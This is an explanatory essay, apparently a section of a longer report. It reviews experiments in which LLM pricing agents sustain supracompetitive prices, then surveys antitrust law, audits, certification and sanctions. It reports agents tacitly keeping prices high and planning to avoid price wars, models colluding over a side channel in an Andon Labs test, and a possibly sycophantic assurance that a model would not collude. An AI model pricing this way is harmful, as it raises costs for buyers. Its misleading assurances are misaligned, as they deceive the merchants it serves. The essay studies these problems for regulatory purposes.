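The Claude and Gemini markets confirm the original finding under harder conditions. With four Q-learning programs, Calvano and his coauthors had found a profit gain of 56 percent. The GPT-5 Nano firms charged more than a monopolist would, which drove away so many customers that they earned less than competing firms would. Under the looser definition this counts as algorithmic collusion, although no firm benefits. Something similar happened in 4 of the 20 Gemini runs, where prices stayed at the opening 3.00. About 93 in 100 customers buy nothing at that price, yet the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium.

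Lee's data also complicate the explanation based on price wars. DeepSeek agents mentioned price wars in 53 percent of their notes and Claude agents in 4 percent, but prices stayed much higher in Claude markets. An agent may, however, write about price wars because it is in one. Retaliation was also uncommon where prices were high. When a rival newly undercut them by at least a cent after period 30, Gemini firms lowered their price in the next period 22 percent of the time and Claude firms 18 percent. These agents seem to keep their prices high largely because they have stopped adjusting them.

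Mixing models did not reliably restore competition. Mixed markets reached 31 percent of the possible extra profit on average and single-model markets 40 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. The market with Gemini and Claude reached 92 percent, more than either model did alone. The market with all four models reached 2 percent, which Lee calls a significant reduction. Its p-value is 0.017 on its own but 0.117 after correction for the seven mixed markets Lee tested. None of the seven effects is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold after that correction, so the idea that a variety of models protects buyers is plausible but unproven.

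The division of profit is clearer. In mixed markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini opened and settled at the highest prices, and its rivals then sold more by charging a few cents less. The P2 agent had gained from its P1 rival in much the same way.

### What the agent sees and what it decides

In the market that Fish and colleagues used, a seller keeps some customers even when its rival is cheaper. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, also studied a market in which all buyers go to the cheapest seller. Competition there should push the price down to cost, and most ordinary learning programs ended up close to it. The researchers paired seven such programs in every combination. If we exclude one method that often kept prices high, 20 of the 21 remaining pairings were in the competitive range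 after ten million periods.

Language-model agents built like those of Fish and colleagues kept prices high even in this market. They saw the full record of recent prices, including the rival's, and chose one price in every period. In a cheaper design, the model received a summary of past results and assigned probabilities to a list of possible prices once every 25 periods. The software then drew prices using those probabilities. When two of these agents competed, prices moved towards the competitive range. Bichler and colleagues think that a raw price record makes a shared high price easy to recognise and maintain, whereas agents given a summary search among prices and assign less probability to high prices that have failed. The two designs differ in several ways, so comparing them does not show which difference matters most.

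Their results also bear on the objection that rivals can easily exploit a learning program. Language-model agents earned more than ordinary learning programs because they adapted faster, so a firm could have good reason to adopt them. Most of that advantage disappeared against programs that used the rival's price to calculate what each price they hadn't chosen would have earned.

Asking a language model for fewer decisions does not by itself make prices competitive. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), language models chose a complete pricing rule at the start of each of five repeated games, in the same setting as human participants. GLM-5, with reasoning switched on, reached higher prices than any human group or any other model in the study.

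Agents in real markets may also be able to message each other, which would make it much easier to agree on a price. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs in which language models could communicate by means other than prices and used them to collude.

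## What the findings mean for antitrust and for regulating AI agents, 2024–2026

Fish and colleagues have softened their policy conclusion since March 2024, when they wrote in the abstract that their findings "underscore the need for antitrust regulation". By November 2024 they had changed this to "uncover unique challenges to any future regulation", which does not commit them to supporting regulation. In both abstracts they wrote that the agents "autonomously collude", but in later ones they write that the agents reach supracompetitive prices and profits. They still refer to autonomous algorithmic collusion in the discussion section of the August 2026 version, with a footnote reminding readers that they mean this in the looser sense.

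The questions at the end of the paper also changed. In November 2024, Gonczarowski and his coauthors asked whether certain terms in prompts should be "mandated or forbidden". They dropped that question from the August 2026 version, which proposes no rule. There they ask what good practice would look like, how firms should monitor the "strategic intentions" of their pricing programs and what generative AI means for policy.

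### Innocent instructions and innocent merchants

Much of the concern in the paper is about wording. P1, the text that led to higher prices, contains only things a shopkeeper might say to a new employee. A list of forbidden phrases would have to include something close to "focus on profit", and it might need rewriting for every model, since GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 responded differently to the same two texts.

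Fish and colleagues also imagine a merchant who does not want to collude and asks the model whether it will. When they put this question to ChatGPT in October 2024, it answered that it would not help them collude or form a cartel, and that coordinating prices with competitors is illegal and unethical in many countries. Several merchants could each receive this assurance, let the model set their prices in good faith and still end up with high prices. Fish and colleagues see the mismatch as a possible case of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to please the user. A simpler reading is that the question was about cartels, and an agent that only watches public prices does not form one, so the answer could be legally correct and still not help the merchant.

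The authors offer a further argument as conjecture. Language models train on public text, including antitrust cases and academic papers on collusion, and might learn to collude from it. More antitrust cases about pricing agents would add to this text, so the cases could end up encouraging the conduct they were meant to stop. Nobody has tested this. The same documents also explain that price fixing is a crime, so training on them could either encourage or discourage collusion.

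In June 2025 the three authors addressed the wider problem in *Navigating the Space Between Collision and Collusion in an Economy of AI Agents*, an article for the TechREG Chronicle, a periodical on technology regulation. According to its abstract, each agent must serve its own user, and the whole system of interacting agents must also serve society. Agents need to coordinate to work together well, but in some settings coordination does harm. Useful and harmful coordination are hard to separate because both can rely on the same ability. An agent that can predict its rival's next move may be useful in negotiating or scheduling deliveries, but when it sets prices, the same ability helps it avoid a price war that would have benefited buyers.

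### What the Sherman Act requires

US law on price fixing rests on section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids any "contract, combination … or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. As *Slaying the Pricing Hydra* (2026) explains, a firm does not violate section 1 by following a competitor's price increase without a prior agreement. Courts sometimes infer an agreement from parallel prices, but they ask for more evidence, such as meetings between the firms or conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone.

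The GPT-4 agents provide very little of this evidence. Each firm has its own agent, the agents see only public prices, and a firm acting alone has reason to keep its price high if a cut might start a price war. SCOCAblog's *The limits of competition regulation in an AI-driven market* describes nearly the same situation as a gap in the law, where several firms use independent pricing programs with no shared platform, data exchange or human contact.

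When an agent writes a plan to avoid price wars in a file that only it reads, the plan records a decision that its firm made by itself, which is lawful. The same plan would be damaging evidence of an agreement if the firm had emailed it to a rival.

The position changes once agents exchange messages. Linklaters' *Agentic AI* gives the example of competitors that hide text in their regular publications to make each other's agents raise prices by a set percentage on a set date. Firms that do this knowingly have an ordinary agreement made through a new channel. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp goes further in what appears to be a reply to a reader of the *Algorithmic Price Fixing* newsletter, writing that if communication between agents foreseeably leads to collusion, the human operator has a duty to prevent it. That standard would shift attention from what a firm agreed to do to what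 it should have expected, and research like that of Fish and colleagues makes it harder for a firm to say that it did not expect collusion. The reply does not settle whether operators have the same duty when their agents only watch prices.

### Shared pricing tools

Enforcement has concentrated on competitors that use the same pricing service, an arrangement lawyers call a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. Suarez, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI*, describe a central party, the hub, that makes separate agreements with competing firms, the spokes. Traditionally, there is a violation only if the competitors also have at least an implied agreement among themselves, called the rim.

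The best-known case is against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords. In August 2024 the Justice Department and several states sued the company, alleging that its software used non-public rental data from competing landlords to recommend rents to those same landlords. RealPage agreed to settle with the department in November 2025. The settlement bars it from using competitors' current non-public data to work out rents, and allows it to train its models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old. Mondaq's *Collusion by Code* sums up the restriction as a ban on real-time, granular pricing data.

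None of these restrictions would have affected the GPT-4 experiment, because the agents had no non-public data about their rival. Both agents ran on the same OpenAI model, but it did not act as a hub by carrying information from one firm to the other. In August 2025, a federal appeals court similarly held in *Gibson v. Cendyn* that hotels had not restrained trade by each licensing the same pricing software; the claim before it did not rest on the software pooling their confidential data. Suarez and colleagues show how little would have to change for an AI agent to pass information between competitors. Five manufacturers could each ask the same agent for the most profitable price, and it could use what each had told it to advise the others, without any of them knowing.

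The Justice Department has since threatened criminal charges over shared pricing tools. On 14 May 2026 Daniel Glad, its acting head of criminal antitrust enforcement, gave a speech in San Francisco titled *Old Crime, New Code*. According to ArentFox Schiff's *DOJ Warns That AI and Algorithmic Pricing Tools Can Trigger Criminal Antitrust Liability*, Glad said that software "does not change the rule" against collusion. Competitors that feed non-public pricing data into a shared algorithm or LLM and rely on its output may be committing price fixing that is illegal per se, so prosecutors need not prove harm to competition.

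This theory has not really been tested in court. A&O Shearman's *US DOJ signals criminal risk for AI powered pricing tools* notes that a 2015 prosecution involving pricing algorithms ended in a plea deal, and that the department considered criminal charges over rent-setting software before choosing a civil case. The speech also changes little for a merchant acting in good faith. DLA Piper's *Old Crime, New Code* (2026) reads it as a warning about the "knowing use of an algorithm" to do what a simple agreement would, and a merchant whose agent watches public prices has neither shared data nor knowingly joined an agreement.

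### State, federal and European rules

California has gone further than federal law. Its Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers "common pricing algorithms", which it defines as any method, used by two or more persons, that uses competitor data to recommend, set or influence a price. The definition is not limited to non-public data, so two shops that paste each other's public prices into the same LLM could arguably fall under it. But the law only bans using such a tool as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing someone else into adopting the price it recommends, and independent agents do neither.

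The bill's change to court procedure may matter more for LLM agents. Plaintiffs under California's antitrust law no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action; they only have to allege a plausible agreement. More cases should therefore reach the stage where firms must hand over documents, which could include an LLM agent's prompts and plans.

New York's main rule, in force since December 2025, bars landlords from setting rents with software that collects and analyses data from several landlords and then recommends terms. A broad reading of the rule might cover an LLM agent that gathered competing rents and advised a single landlord, but it would not cover an agent that prices groceries. A separate New York law requires sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price, so it does not apply to agents that charge everyone the same.

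Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act in 2024 and again in 2025. Its central ban covers pricing algorithms that use non-public competitor data, so it would not apply to the agents in these experiments. The bill would also let antitrust enforcers demand information about how a firm's pricing algorithm works, and that power could extend to an independent agent.

European law has a similar gap. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm is liable for its pricing algorithm much as it is for an employee under its control, so it cannot excuse illegal pricing by blaming its software. But pricing is illegal only if it involves an agreement or at least a concerted practice, and European courts allow firms to adapt intelligently to what their competitors do. Suarez and colleagues add that European courts have upheld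 fines on outside companies that helped a cartel operate, a precedent that could matter to providers of shared agents. In British cases on football kits, toys and dairy products, firms were punished for passing information through an intermediary, although a firm has a defence if it did not know that the intermediary would pass its data on.

The enacted rules mostly cover shared tools and pooled data. Fish and colleagues cite a 2023 OECD report, among other sources, for the view that autonomous algorithmic collusion is the hardest form to regulate, but also the hardest to sustain.

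### What a court could order

The gap in the law is partly deliberate. Donald Turner, who once headed the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that courts have no workable remedy when a few firms keep prices high without an agreement, because judges are not equipped to decide what a reasonable price is and cannot order a firm to ignore what its competitors charge. Judge Richard Posner disagreed. As The Capitol Forum's *New Technologies, Old Assumptions* recounts, he argued that a firm makes an implicit offer when it raises its price, and its competitors accept by matching it. The article supports Posner's view and calls for courts to prohibit algorithmic pricing that leads to sustained supracompetitive prices.

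In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, Sethi (2026) argues that software removes Turner's difficulty. Because algorithms follow predictable rules, experts can test whether a program's strategy is anticompetitive. If it is, a court can order the firm to stop using the program, and the court doesn't have to set prices or hide public information. This approach works well for a Q-learning program, whose complete strategy is a table of numbers.

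This approach works less well for an LLM, because the same agent can behave differently from run to run and its written plans may not reveal why it chose a price. Experts could still run the agent thousands of times against a test rival, which they can't do with a human manager. But the court would also have to say what the firm should use instead. If it ordered a firm to replace prompt P1 with prompt P2, GPT-4's prices would fall but still be too high.

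Courts would also risk banning useful software. Truth on the Market's *Legal Challenges to Algorithmic Pricing May Undermine Market-Process Improvements* (2025) argues that properly monitored pricing algorithms make markets more efficient and improve access to goods. Fisher (2025), writing for the American Antitrust Institute, doubts many such claims because vendors sell these tools as a way to raise revenue and higher prices have replaced lower ones in real markets. At a Washington forum in March 2026, the law professor Eric Posner said it was "not going to be easy" to separate reasonable pricing programs from those that take rivals' prices into account (MLex, 2026). He wanted to see first how firms use them in practice.

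### Auditing prices

Hartline, Long and Zhang, in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), propose a test based on a seller's records. The auditor groups the periods by the price the seller charged and asks, for each group, how much more the seller would have earned with the best alternative price if its rivals' prices had stayed the same. A seller passes if it could not have gained much. The test requires neither an agreement nor access to the seller's pricing program.

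In the market from the first section, both firms would pass such an audit at the competitive price of 1.47, because neither could have earned more at another price. Both would clearly fail at the monopoly price of 1.92, where each earns 33.7 but could have earned about 41 by charging 1.66. At 1.69, the average price for P2, each earns 30.1 and could have earned 31.7 by charging 1.57. Random changes in demand could easily hide this gain of only about 5 percent unless the auditor has a lot of data.

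The auditor also has to know how much the seller would have sold at prices it did not charge. Hartline and his coauthors expect sellers to collect this information, and a good pricing program can be extended to do so. An agent that settles on a price and stops experimenting, as many of Lee's did, provides almost none. Another obstacle is that a firm that fails the audit has not necessarily broken any law. A human shopkeeper who keeps prices high for fear of a price war would fail, as would a badly designed agent that charges far too much and loses money as a result. Legislators would have to decide whether to hold software to a stricter standard than people.

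An audit of this kind has an important advantage over tests that look for punishment, such as Calvano's forced price cuts. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues proved in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2025) that high prices can arise without punishment. In their model, one seller installs a learning program with a standard guarantee that, over time, it will earn about as much as it would have with the best single fixed price. The other seller then picks a pricing policy, which may be as simple as drawing prices at random from a fixed range that includes high ones.

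Against such a seller, the learning program does best by also charging a high price, and both earn well. More generally, prices end up high whenever the second seller earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random. Neither seller threatens the other, and the second doesn't have to react to the first at all.

A regulator who forced price cuts and watched for retaliation could clear both the learning program and its competitor. But the audit should flag the competitor, because it could have earned more by steadily undercutting the learning program's high price. This difference matters for LLM agents, which may keep prices high without punishing price cuts.

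### Certificates and sanctions

A regulator could also require pricing agents to pass a test before firms may use them. This would help good-faith merchants, who have no practical way to run 300-period simulations, and EconEvals already offers a method. But it would be hard to decide what to certify, because prices depend on more than the model. A useful certificate would have to cover the model together with its instructions, its memory and the data it sees, and any change to these could require a new test. Even then, a test that pairs an agent only with copies of itself might not be enough, because it would have underestimated the profits in Lee's mixed market of Gemini and Claude.

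Penalties do not require predicting how agents will behave. *Institutional AI* (2026) compared penalties with simple instructions in a market where LLM agents choose quantities rather than prices. One condition banned collusion in the agents' prompts. In another, a separate program monitored the market and applied published sanctions when it detected signs of coordination. Severe collusion occurred in 50 percent of runs without rules and 5.6 percent with sanctions, while the written ban brought no reliable improvement. Garra's pricing results were similar, although the warning in that study did have some effect.

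In both experiments, the researchers designed the market and knew what competition in it would look like. Real authorities lack this knowledge and would need something like the audit above to decide when a sanction is due. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026), which compares the tools used against human cartels with possible AI versions, identifies further obstacles. It may be impossible to tell which agent caused a joint outcome, and a penalised agent can be copied or modified so that the penalty no longer applies. Fining the firm avoids the second problem but not the first. Leniency programmes, which spare the first cartel member to confess, would also be much less effective if the merchants did not know they had anything to confess.
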